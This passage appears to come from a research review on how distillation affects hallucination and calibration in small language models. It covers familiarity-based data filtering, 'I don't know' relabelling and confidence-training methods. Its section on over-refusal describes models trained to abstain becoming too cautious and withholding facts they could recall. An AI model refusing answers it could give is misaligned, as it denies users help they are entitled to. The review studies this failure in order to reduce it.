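Adding familiarity to the quality score raised accuracy by about 7 points with the same amount of data, so the gain doesn't come just from training on less data. Selecting data by familiarity alone produced the most accurate biographies but made the model much worse at following instructions. Si and colleagues attribute this decline to ignoring other qualities of the data, such as how complex the instructions are. Unlike the models in the previous study, the NOVA model kept its biographies about as detailed as before.

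However, the NOVA model, like every other model in the comparison, answered every biography request, and about half of its claims were still unsupported. The filter had removed many examples of unfounded assertion but hadn't supplied examples of abstaining. Si and colleagues report that the trained model gave lower probabilities to its own worst answers, which they present as evidence that NOVA reduces overconfidence, but they checked only 15 answers per model.

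### Does filtering give up new knowledge?

Developers often distil a model because the teacher has information that the student lacks, and dropping every unfamiliar example would lose that information. Keeping only what the student knows best isn't ideal either, since Gekhman and colleagues got their highest accuracy by training on facts that the model recalled only some of the time. Those examples probably give the student practice at retrieving facts it has stored but can't yet produce reliably.

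Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for a way to train on new facts with less damage. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned about 2,000 of them, and the rest stayed unknown. When all the fine-tuning questions about birth years were about unknown people, accuracy on the birth years of known people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%.

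The mix of known and unknown examples within each type of fact mattered more than the overall share of unknown ones. Even a small number of unknown birth years did severe damage if the training data contained no known ones. When known birth years stayed in, accuracy fell slowly until unknown ones dominated. A filter should therefore leave some known examples of every type of fact, even if it can't remove all the unknown ones.

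Their remedy, KnownPatch, puts known examples at the end of training. In the hardest test, all the earlier training data was unknown, and known examples made up the last 5, 10 or 20%. With 20%, the model was nearly as accurate on the invented people as a model trained only on known facts, and slightly more accurate on real questions from Wikidata. Even 5% at the end worked substantially better than shuffling the known examples into the rest of the data. The known examples also helped with types of fact that they didn't cover. KnownPatch requires little sampling, because the developer needs only a small set of known examples and can stop once there are enough.

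Dang and colleagues attribute the damage to changes in attention. Training on unknown people reduced the model's attention to the person's name, and training on known people increased it. This fits the averaging argument, because a model that gives a name less weight is less able to tell people apart. To test this explanation, the researchers penalized changes in the attention layers' output, and accuracy fell much less. But on the Wikidata questions, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to names dropped further, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

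These tests show that KnownPatch protects old knowledge. They all used facts the model already knew, so they don't test whether the patched model would admit ignorance about a person it had never encountered.

An earlier approach introduces new facts gradually. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted 169,164 questions into Gekhman's four categories and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the MaybeKnown ones. They then sorted the questions again and, for a second stage, added those that had been too hard but were now MaybeKnown, along with a fifth of the questions the model now answered reliably. Qwen2-7B's accuracy rose from 29.9% before training to 33.0% after the first stage and 33.8% after the second. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 31.6%, 39.2% and 39.6%. A third stage gave no further improvement.

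The reclassification was partly noise. When the researchers tested the original model twice, 5.1% of the questions in the two lowest categories moved up to MaybeKnown by chance, compared with 7.0% after Qwen's first stage of training. Most of the questions that seemed to have become learnable may therefore have been no more familiar than before. Another 3.7% jumped from the two lowest categories to HighlyKnown, which never happened in the retest, so the model got better at recalling some facts outside its training set. Only 3% of the questions that began as Unknown reached either of the upper two categories, so gradual training mainly recovers facts the student had stored weakly and does little for facts it lacks.

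The sorting also required a lot of computation. At 170 answers per question, one pass over the dataset takes nearly 29 million answers, although each is short. Ten answers per question would reduce the total to 1.7 million but lead to more mistakes in the labels. Si and colleagues acknowledge that NOVA's sampling takes extra time, but point out that it happens before training and doesn't slow the finished model. A developer who trains students of several sizes has to repeat the sampling for each one.

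### "I don't know" labels and over-refusal

Relabelling addresses the gap that NOVA leaves by giving the student examples of abstaining on questions it can't answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the best-known method, R-Tuning (2024), as finding the questions that the model answers wrongly, then fine-tuning the model to refuse them. Kang and colleagues had shown that the first step is necessary because refusals that ignore what the model knows don't teach it to abstain selectively.

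Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *UALIGN*, compared R-Tuning with other methods on three sets of factual questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted it as unknown if all ten were wrong. These are averages for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Known questions answered correctly | All questions answered correctly or rightly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 65.6% | 40.3% |
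| Fine-tuning on every answer | 61.5% | 38.2% |
| R-Tuning | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| UALIGN | 70.7% | 43.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse on both measures. R-Tuning recovered about 60% of the loss, but the model was still slightly worse than with no fine-tuning. A developer who has to fine-tune would benefit from R-Tuning, but these results don't support using it to improve a model that already works. UALIGN did better by giving the model estimates of its own uncertainty and then using reinforcement learning.

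The usual objection to such labels is that they can cause over-refusal. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that models trained to abstain can become too cautious or go on hallucinating. Mislabelled examples are one likely cause, because a fact the student produces one time in ten is often labelled with a refusal. The student then learns to withhold similar facts it could have recalled. *GRAIT* (2025) tries to limit this by training on only part of the relabelled data. It uses gradients to estimate how each example would affect the model's answers on a separate set of questions, then selects examples that encourage refusal on unknown questions with as little effect as possible on known ones.

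The order of training matters too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy. The reverse order preserved ability and accuracy while still producing both kinds of refusal.

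Refusal training also misses some errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers based on associations the model has stored about a subject from wrong answers with no such basis. A Llama model trained to refuse questions that led to errors with no such basis refused 82% of new questions of that kind. When models were trained on questions that led to association-based errors, the refusal rate on new ones was only 33%. Refusal training may therefore work well for a painter the student has no information about, but poorly for one it has confused with somebody else.

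The behaviour can also depend on the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on data in which half the prompts told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. People who download an open-weight model write their own system prompts, so they could lose the behaviour without noticing.

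More recent methods keep R-Tuning's labelling idea but use reinforcement learning. *TIAR* (2026) labels a question "I don't know" if none of the model's sampled answers is correct, then rewards the model for answering or abstaining appropriately. REIN estimates the boundary of the model's knowledge from its current samples, so the estimate can change as the model learns. A fixed file records what the student knew before training and may be out of date by the end.

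### Filters that aim only at capability

Choosing data to suit the student doesn't necessarily make it more honest. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose a method called GRAPE, which collects answers to the same prompt from several models and keeps the one that the untrained student finds most probable. Using the average over tokens, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage, the choice is

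$$y^{\text{fit}} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{R}(x)} \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of candidate answers, $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the student before training. On coding and mathematics tests, Mistral 7B averaged 36.3 after training on these answers. It averaged 32.7 after training on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest teacher in the pool, and the same after training on three times as much unselected data. The best-fitting answer was therefore more useful than the strongest teacher's answer.

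GRAPE scores wording, layout and content together, and always keeps an answer. If every candidate answer names a birthplace the student doesn't know, GRAPE picks the one with the most natural phrasing, and the student still learns to name a town. The reported tests cover coding, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but not hallucination or calibration.

A version that needs less computation would be even less suitable for honesty. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) uses probabilities saved during the teacher's training instead of scoring the data separately for each student. In mathematics, the solutions that were most probable for the teacher were often also the most probable for the student. For facts, this shortcut would fail in exactly the cases that matter, because an obscure birthplace can be highly probable for a teacher that has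 stored it and improbable for a student that hasn't.

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, use a procedure that looks much like student-relative filtering but has the opposite aim. They gave 7,496 mathematics problems to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and to each student, with eight attempts per problem, and sorted the problems by who solved them more often:

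| Result over eight attempts | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher solves it, student never does | 23.2% | 7.4% |
| Student solves it, but less often than the teacher | 53.9% | 36.1% |
| Student solves it more often | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| No difference | 19.3% | 48.8% |

The same problems thus gave each student a very different training set, as in the invented example. But an honesty filter would drop or relabel the problems in the first row, whereas this method trains on them with forward KL so that the student learns steps it would rarely try. It uses reverse KL for the second row and skips the remaining problems. When the method also selected individual tokens, the 0.6B student averaged 28.9% accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.0% for ordinary on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Skipping problems without the other changes lowered accuracy to 25.7%,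 although those runs also had fewer training steps. Most results come from a single run.

Keeping the hardest problems makes sense in mathematics, where a student that has failed a problem eight times may still learn a method it can reuse. On factual questions, the same selection would train the student mostly on answers it has no grounds to give.

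## Can a student be trained to express its own uncertainty?

A student can be trained to express its own uncertainty, at least on short questions whose answers a program can check. Several recent methods train a model to state a confidence close to its own success rate, and some do so without making it less accurate. These methods work less well on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, and there is little evidence that a student that states its confidence accurately also writes more cautious prose.

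Researchers use "uncertainty-aware distillation" and similar names for methods with three different aims. Some methods give less weight to the teacher's outputs where the teacher seems unreliable. This can keep some of the teacher's errors out of the student, but the student may still assert things it doesn't know. Other methods train a separate small model to predict when a language model is likely to be wrong, which can warn users but doesn't change the language model's text. A third group trains the student to state how likely it is to be right, and only this approach directly makes the student's statements more honest.

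### Overwriting the confidence line

CaOPD, short for calibration-aware on-policy distillation, is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose in *The Illusion of Certainty* for students that copy the confidence of a teacher with the solution in its prompt. It keeps the teacher's guidance on how to answer but replaces the confidence number with one measured on the student. For one question, with eight attempts of which three are correct, it works like this:

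1. The student answers the question $K = 8$ times without any help.
2. A checker marks each answer as right or wrong, and the program works out the share that are right. This success rate is $3/8 = 0.375$.
3. The student writes another answer, ending with a confidence of, say, 0.95. The program replaces this number with 0.375 and leaves the rest of the answer alone.
4. The program makes the same change in the teacher's prompt, where the worked example usually ends with a confidence close to 1.
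5. Training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's on every token, with the same reverse KL loss as before.

The method depends mostly on its last two steps. The loss compares the two models' whole distributions at each position, and a teacher with 0.375 in its prompt will tend to favour 0.375 in the confidence line. The reasoning target hardly changes, because the worked example contains the same reasoning.

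If the student's true success rate on this question is 37.5%, stating a confidence of 0.95 gives an expected Brier score of 0.375 × 0.05² + 0.625 × 0.95² ≈ 0.57. Stating 0.375 lowers it to 0.23. The target is set per question, so correct and incorrect attempts both get 0.375.

Eight attempts give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 17 percentage points in this example. Zhang and colleagues tried between 1 and 32 attempts and found little benefit beyond eight. With one attempt, the target can only be 0 or 1. Because the student writes its confidence as text, training it on a mixture of "0.0" and "1.0" may teach it to write one or the other rather than a number in between. The program recomputes the success rate from new attempts during training, so the target follows the student's progress.

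### Accuracy and calibration together

The table compares each student after standard distillation and after CaOPD. In standard distillation, the teacher's prompt includes either a demonstration (SDFT) or one of the student's own successes (SDPO).

| Student, task and method | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap in points | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science, SDFT | 49.1% → 50.0% | 48.1 → −11.8 | 0.486 → 0.266 |
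| Qwen3-8B, science, SDPO | 80.6% → 80.3% | 12.9 → −3.3 | 0.157 → 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools, SDFT | 67.6% → 70.6% | 32.0 → −0.7 | 0.321 → 0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools, SDPO | 66.2% → 70.9% | 31.1 → −5.7 | 0.298 → 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, SDFT | 45.2% → 44.8% | 43.0 → 8.1 | 0.429 → 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, SDPO | 63.0% → 64.0% | 31.9 → 22.7 | 0.286 → 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools, SDFT | 67.6% → 72.1% | 30.5 → 17.0 | 0.304 → 0.177 |
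| Olmo-3-7B, tools, SDPO | 68.0% → 67.6% | 30.5 → 11.0 | 0.314 → 0.180 |

Accuracy never fell by more than half a point, and calibration improved in all eight comparisons. The accuracy gains on the tool tasks mean little, because the test set has only about 68 questions and two extra correct answers add 3 points.

Qwen3-8B became underconfident, most of all on science under SDFT, where it was right half the time but stated a mean confidence of 38%. Underconfidence is the safer error, but a user who discarded every answer with a stated confidence below 50% would lose many correct ones. Olmo-3-7B stayed overconfident throughout, by up to 23 points.

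Qwen3-8B's gap of −0.7 on the tool tasks, the smallest in the table, is misleading because errors in opposite directions cancelled in the average. The model's expected calibration error was still 0.228. Its confidence had become informative again, however. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had strictly higher confidence 55.5% of the time, up from 8.5% after standard SDFT.

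Reinforcement learning offers another route, which is to penalise bad confidence statements in the reward. Zhang and colleagues compared CaOPD with two such methods, RLCR, which adds the Brier score to the reward, and CAR, a variant with a different penalty. GRPO and SDPO are the versions without any calibration training. These are the results on science questions:

| Method | Qwen accuracy | Qwen calibration error | Qwen Brier | Olmo accuracy | Olmo calibration error | Olmo Brier |
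|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.5% | 0.169 | 0.184 | 59.7% | 0.353 | 0.322 |
| RLCR | 65.8% | 0.143 | 0.152 | 53.4% | 0.229 | 0.266 |
| CAR | 61.6% | 0.151 | 0.148 | 50.8% | 0.243 | 0.261 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 0.157 | 0.177 | 63.0% | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| CaOPD with SDPO | 80.3% | 0.141 | 0.134 | 64.0% | 0.241 | 0.210 |

CaOPD and RLCR have about the same calibration error, though RLCR does slightly better for Olmo. They differ more in accuracy. RLCR left Qwen 9 points less accurate than GRPO, while CaOPD left it about as accurate as SDPO. Part of CaOPD's lead in accuracy comes from SDPO, which was already 6 points ahead of GRPO before any calibration.

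### Confidence in words

An earlier method needs no teacher. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, had a model answer each of 20,000 questions 100 times and grouped answers with the same meaning. An answer's share of the 100 attempts is a first estimate of the model's confidence in it. This share may differ from the probability that the answer is right, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time. They therefore checked the model's answers against the correct ones and fitted a curve that converts each share into a probability of being right. If answers with a share of 90% were right 70% of the time, the curve would convert 90% to 70%.

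Finally, they sorted the converted values into five levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", added the matching phrase to each answer, and fine-tuned the model on these answers. The table compares the trained models with the same models when only prompted to state their confidence. AUROC measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the last column covers answers given with high or very high confidence.

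| Model and test | AUROC | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MMLU | 0.548 → 0.743 | 61.3% → 53.2% | 64.7% → 75.9% |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 → 0.693 | 63.7% → 60.1% | 64.3% → 76.6% |
| Llama 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 → 0.784 | 68.5% → 65.3% | 71.2% → 83.3% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 → 0.632 | 72.1% → 71.2% | 73.8% → 80.0% |

The phrases became much more useful after training. Before it, Llama's confidence was no guide to accuracy on SocialIQA, a test about social situations. Answers at its lowest confidence level were right 68% of the time, and answers at its highest were right 65% of the time. However, overall accuracy fell after training in all four cases, by up to 8 points.

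The training data may explain part of that loss. To learn when to write "very low confidence", a model needs examples of answers that deserve it, and most of those are wrong. Fine-tuning on them also teaches the model the wrong answers. Hager and colleagues measured this trade-off on a smaller model. Adding up to two incorrect answers per question raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.751 but lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.9%, so they used at most one in the main experiments. CaOPD largely avoids the problem because its teacher is given the solution and still pushes the student's reasoning towards the right answer.

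The method also works best on questions the model hasn't trained on. With FLAN-T5, whose earlier training included the questions used for calibration, the model's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the trained phrases did.

### Probe scores as labels

A success rate is a natural label for confidence, but other labels may be easier to learn. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got better results on factual questions with labels from the model's internal activations. Their method, Probe-SD, begins with a linear probe that uses the activations just before the final answer to predict whether the answer will be right. They trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and then applied it to other question sets.

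On EntityQuestions, which asks about often obscure people and places, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.529, compared with 0.014 for the probe. The probe's AUROC was 0.913. Yao and colleagues list Qwen3-14B among the models that learned to reason by distillation alone, so a distilled model can evidently hold a good internal signal of which factual questions it will answer correctly. Without a measurement from before distillation, the result doesn't show whether distillation weakened that signal.

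Xi and colleagues then trained a student to express this signal in its text. They sampled 20 responses from the model to each TriviaQA training question, scored each response with the probe, and replaced every confidence number in it with that score. In one response, the model reasoned that the first UK city to be a European City of Culture was York, wrote that it was not fully sure, and gave a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 66, so they changed both the number in the reasoning and the final one to 66. The right answer is Glasgow, so 66 was still too high, but better than 85. They fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 such responses, and the resulting student states its confidence without the probe. Brown and Russell had also trained a student on a probe's predictions, but it was a classifier that wrote no text.

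The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. "Other sets" is the average over three factual question sets that played no part in training.

| Source of the stated confidence | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Accuracy, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 25.8% |
| Original, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 25.8% |
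| Trained on success rates | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 27.8% |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 25.8% |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 27.9% |
| Probe-SD, one label per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 28.0% |

Rescaling the original numbers worked very well on TriviaQA and poorly elsewhere. ConfTuner, which uses a Brier score to train only the final number, separated right from wrong answers better than Probe-SD but was slightly less well calibrated. The small gains in accuracy came from starting with the base model, since a student trained without the new labels also became slightly more accurate.

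The comparison with success rates bears most directly on CaOPD, which uses success rates as labels. They estimated the model's accuracy on each training question more closely than the probe did, but produced a worse student. To find out why, Xi and colleagues built hybrid labels. When they kept the success-rate ranking of the examples but used the probe's values, calibration error on the other sets stayed at 0.233. Using the probe's ranking with the success-rate values lowered it to 0.145, about 70% of the way to Probe-SD. Nearly all of the benefit was on questions the model almost never gets right, where false confidence does the most harm.

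Their explanation is that a success rate partly reflects differences between questions that the model's activations don't encode. The student can memorise these differences for the training questions but can't detect them in new ones. The probe's ranking is computed from the activations, so the student can learn to read it from them. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't directly test CaOPD, which updates its success rates during training and also has the student learn from a teacher that has the solution.

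The probe doesn't reliably detect false beliefs that the model holds firmly, so the student will still sound sure of them after this training. Xi and colleagues examined multiple-choice questions on which the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The probe's average score for these answers was 0.67, and the other sources of confidence ranged from 0.65 to 0.89.

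### Discounting an unreliable teacher

A teacher is sometimes unsure or wrong, and a student that matches it everywhere will learn from those moments as well. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, try to reduce this with CaRE-KD. At each token, it compares how concentrated the two models' distributions are. With $q$ for the teacher, $\pi$ for the student, $H$ for entropy and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the measure and the loss are

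$$c(q) = 1 - \frac{H(q)}{\log |V|}, \qquad L = g\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + (1-g)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

In the simplest version, $g$ is 1 if the teacher is at least as confident as the student, and 0 otherwise. Training uses forward KL when $g$ is 1, which penalises the student for missing likely answers, and reverse KL when $g$ is 0, which lets the student ignore less likely alternatives.

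A second mechanism, Revival, runs each model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much its predictions vary. Training skips an update when the teacher's variation is high compared with its own past values and the student's is low compared with its own.

Neither rule checks whether the student or the teacher is right. A student that confidently places a painter in Oslo while its teacher is unsure between Bergen and Trondheim meets the condition for skipping, even though it needed to learn the teacher's uncertainty. One version of the loss pushes the student to be more confident when the teacher is comparatively uncertain. This makes sense if the student's confidence rests on correct knowledge, but a student that has learned to guess is often confident without that knowledge.

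CaRE-KD produced modest gains in capability and mixed results in factuality. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained with CaRE-KD scored 73.9%, compared with 72.2% for the best alternative tested. When GPT-5-Mini graded the factuality of answers to general instructions from 0 to 100, CaRE-KD had the highest average for three of five teacher-student pairs. With a small GPT-2 student, it scored 21.0, compared with 19.5 for the next best loss, but with OPT-125M it scored 18.5, compared with 20.2 for the best loss.

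Sengupta and colleagues also checked whether Revival skips the updates on which the teacher is least factual. The teacher scored 25.2 where Revival intervened and 28.6 elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. They don't claim that the mechanism targets hallucinations. Estimating disagreement added about 40% to training time for instruction following and up to 170% for code.

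A simpler approach is to train on the teacher's probabilities alongside the ordinary text. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* that training on ordinary text alone encourages overconfidence because it treats one continuation as the only correct one. For example, after "The student did well in", the next word in the text may be "physics", but "maths" would have been just as reasonable, and the teacher's probabilities cover both.

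They fine-tuned three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters in this way and had them summarise news articles. With the heaviest weight on the teacher, a checking model's consistency score on XSum, a set of BBC articles, rose from 73.8 to 76.2 for Llama 2, from 79.2 to 80.9 for Llama 3.1 and from 76.0 to 77.6 for Qwen2.5. On the other set of articles the gains were between 0.2 and 1.4 points, and a different measure of factuality fell for some students. In summarisation the facts are in the prompt, so these results don't show whether a student recalls facts better or states its confidence more accurately. Doubt about whether to write "physics" or "maths" also differs from doubt about where a painter was born.

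### When one teacher answer stands for many

Developers who receive only text can still recover part of the teacher's uncertainty by asking the same question several times. If a teacher splits its probability 60 to 40 between two dates for a battle, as in the earlier example, the chance that five saved answers all agree is $0.6^5 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.09$, so the student is trained on both dates about 91% of the time.

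Cui and Pei distilled ten small students from GPT-2 on biomedical questions, using one teacher answer per question. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. In another experiment, however, 20 students trained on identical teacher answers varied very slightly more than the teacher. It therefore remains unclear how much variation a single answer removes in practice, at least for models this small.

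Saving more answers helped in any case. The similarity between students' answers and the correct ones rose from 0.319 with one teacher answer per question to 0.353 with five. It reached 0.365 when they also combined the teacher's and the student's estimates, giving each a weight in inverse proportion to its variance:

$$w_T = \frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_S^2}, \qquad w_S = 1 - w_T$$

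Here $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ measure how much the teacher's and the student's answers vary. Simply averaging the teacher's answers worked equally well. The weighting shares Revival's weakness, because a student that repeats the same invented answer has low variance and so gets a high weight.

None of this helps where the teacher is sure of a fact that the student lacks, because all five answers will then agree.

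### Separate predictors

A developer can also train a small network to warn when the language model may be wrong, without changing the model itself. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) built predictors with 600,000 to 10 million parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions and trained each predictor to estimate, from the language model's activations at the end of the question, how much the answers varied in meaning. Wide variation suggests that the model is guessing.

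On TriviaQA, the predictor's AUROC for spotting wrong answers was 0.708, about the same as the 0.699 from sampling 32 answers and measuring their spread. The predictor takes much less compute because it produces its estimate before the model writes anything. A simple probe trained on whether answers were correct did better, at 0.771, though Phillips and colleagues point out that their predictor can also be used to judge whether a particular answer fits the question.

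In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a small stand-in on a closed model's text. A second network is trained to distinguish the stand-in's answers from the closed model's, and training continues until it can't. They then run each new answer from the closed model through the stand-in and use the stand-in's raw scores to estimate uncertainty. They report that a stand-in 1% of the original's size can work, and that the method improves AUROC by an average of 18.2% over the strongest alternatives.

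They chose a small stand-in partly because earlier work found small models better calibrated than large ones. But Claude Opus 4.6 was far better calibrated than the untrained Qwen3-8B on Zhang and colleagues' chemistry questions.

### What each method requires

The last column of the table shows whether a developer could use the method when the only outside teacher is a closed model that returns text.

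| Method | Teacher probabilities | Answer checker | Samples from the student | Hidden states | Text-only teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaOPD | Yes, from the student with extra context | Yes, or a reference answer | 8 per question | No | Yes, as the source of demonstrations |
| Uncertainty Distillation | No | Yes | 100 per question | No | Yes, needs no outside teacher |
| Probe-SD | No | Yes, to train the probe | 20 per question | Yes, in training only | Yes, needs no outside teacher |
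| CaRE-KD | Yes | No | Optional | No, but repeated runs of both models | No |
| Smoothed distillation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Several teacher answers | No | No | Only for variance weighting | No | Yes |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | No | No | 32 per question | Yes, also in use | Yes, needs no outside teacher |
| Small stand-in for a closed model | No | No | No | No, uses the stand-in's raw scores | Yes |

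None of the methods that improve the student's own statements need a closed teacher's probabilities. They require access to the student, which its developer always has, and a way to mark answers right or wrong. A developer could therefore distil a student from a closed model in the ordinary way and then train its confidence. None of the three studies tested this sequence with a larger teacher. In CaOPD the teacher is the student with extra context, and in the other two the model learns from its own responses.

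### Questions without an answer key

The need for a checker limits these methods more than the computation required for sampling does. Zhang and colleagues propose a version of CaOPD that doesn't need one. The teacher, with its extra context, writes a reference answer, and the program counts how many of the student's eight answers agree with it. This is better than counting how often the student's answers agree with each other, because a student that gives the same wrong answer eight times would then get a confidence of 1, instead of the 0 it gets when compared with a correct reference.

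For Qwen3-8B under SDFT, the change made little difference to expected calibration error, which went from 0.266 to 0.271 on science and from 0.228 to 0.240 on the tool tasks. But in SDFT the teacher's extra context is a correct demonstration, so the reference answer was already close to an answer key. The tasks were also multiple-choice questions and tool calls, where it is fairly easy to tell whether two answers agree. A developer who used a closed model's answers as the reference would teach the student to doubt itself wherever the closed model was wrong and the student was right.

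Long answers are also difficult because a single confidence score for a whole biography doesn't show which of its claims to believe. Hager and colleagues suggest that their method could attach a separate confidence phrase to each claim, but they leave this to future work.

### New kinds of task

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CaOPD teaches a general skill of turning internal uncertainty into an accurate number. Their own tests on new tasks support this only weakly:

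| Student, training task → test task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error, before training | Calibration error, after CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, tools → chemistry | 44.3% | 33.4% | 0.587 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry → tools | 64.7% | 95.4% | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools → chemistry | 38.1% | 75.2% | 0.492 | 0.371 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry → tools | 54.4% | 86.4% | 0.367 | 0.320 |

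Calibration improved in all four cases, but only slightly in two, and three of the students were still overconfident by more than 30 points. Confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones in two cases and worse in the other two. Further training on the new task helped some students. After training on the tool tasks and then on chemistry, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of only 0.126 on chemistry.

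Probe-SD held up better, but the change was smaller, from one set of factual questions to another. It did worst on SimpleQA, where Qwen3-14B is right only about 7% of the time. Its calibration error there fell to about a fifth of its original value but stayed well above the error on TriviaQA. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its scores were no longer usable as probabilities. A developer would have to train and check confidence on each broad type of question the student is likely to get.

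### Does an honest number change the prose?

A student can learn to give an honest confidence score after an answer that still sounds certain. In the test that asked for Proverbs 18:24, the CaOPD student made the same kind of mistake as the SDFT student but stated a confidence of 0.10 instead of 1.00. Both introduced the tool call with the same assured sentence, so a reader who saw only the prose would have had no warning.

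CaOPD's design makes this likely, because it changes only the target for the confidence line. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that how much doubt a model expresses in its wording is only loosely related to how much its answers vary in meaning. Training only the number can also make a response contradict itself. In their experiments, about 22% of responses also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning. Among these, ConfTuner's final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the original model.

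Probe-SD reduced such contradictions to 0.1%. It changes the numbers in the reasoning as well as the final one, and a judge model then rejects any response whose wording doesn't fit its new score, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. The student therefore trains on hedged reasoning with low scores and firm reasoning with high ones, which could plausibly affect its tone more widely. However, the main results of all three studies concern confidence statements on short questions. They don't measure whether the student would also hedge in an ordinary paragraph when nobody has asked for a number.

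## What does this mean for open-weight models built on frontier outputs?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many small ones were trained partly on a larger model's output, and companies now build products on them, so a habit of guessing learned through distillation could spread to many products. Public test scores alone don't show that distillation causes this habit. Some open-weight models almost never decline a question, but others decline often, and at least one recent closed model guesses nearly as freely as the worst of the open ones.

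### Who distils from whom

Some developers distill their own models into smaller ones and say so. DeepSeek published the Qwen and Llama students it distilled from R1, and Mansurov and colleagues name Qwen3 and Gemma 3 as other families that use distillation to improve their smaller models. A developer that owns the teacher can use its full output probabilities and query it as often as it likes.

Independent builders usually have less to work with. Closed models return little besides text, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using that text to build competitors. Open-weight teachers are easier to use because a builder can run them and read the token probabilities. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) describe a model of this kind from their company, CTGT. They trained gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the output of the Chinese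 model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The most contentious cases involve distillation that developers have not declared. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even if the accusation is correct, it doesn't establish how much of a given model's training text came from an American teacher, or whether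 that text covered factual questions.

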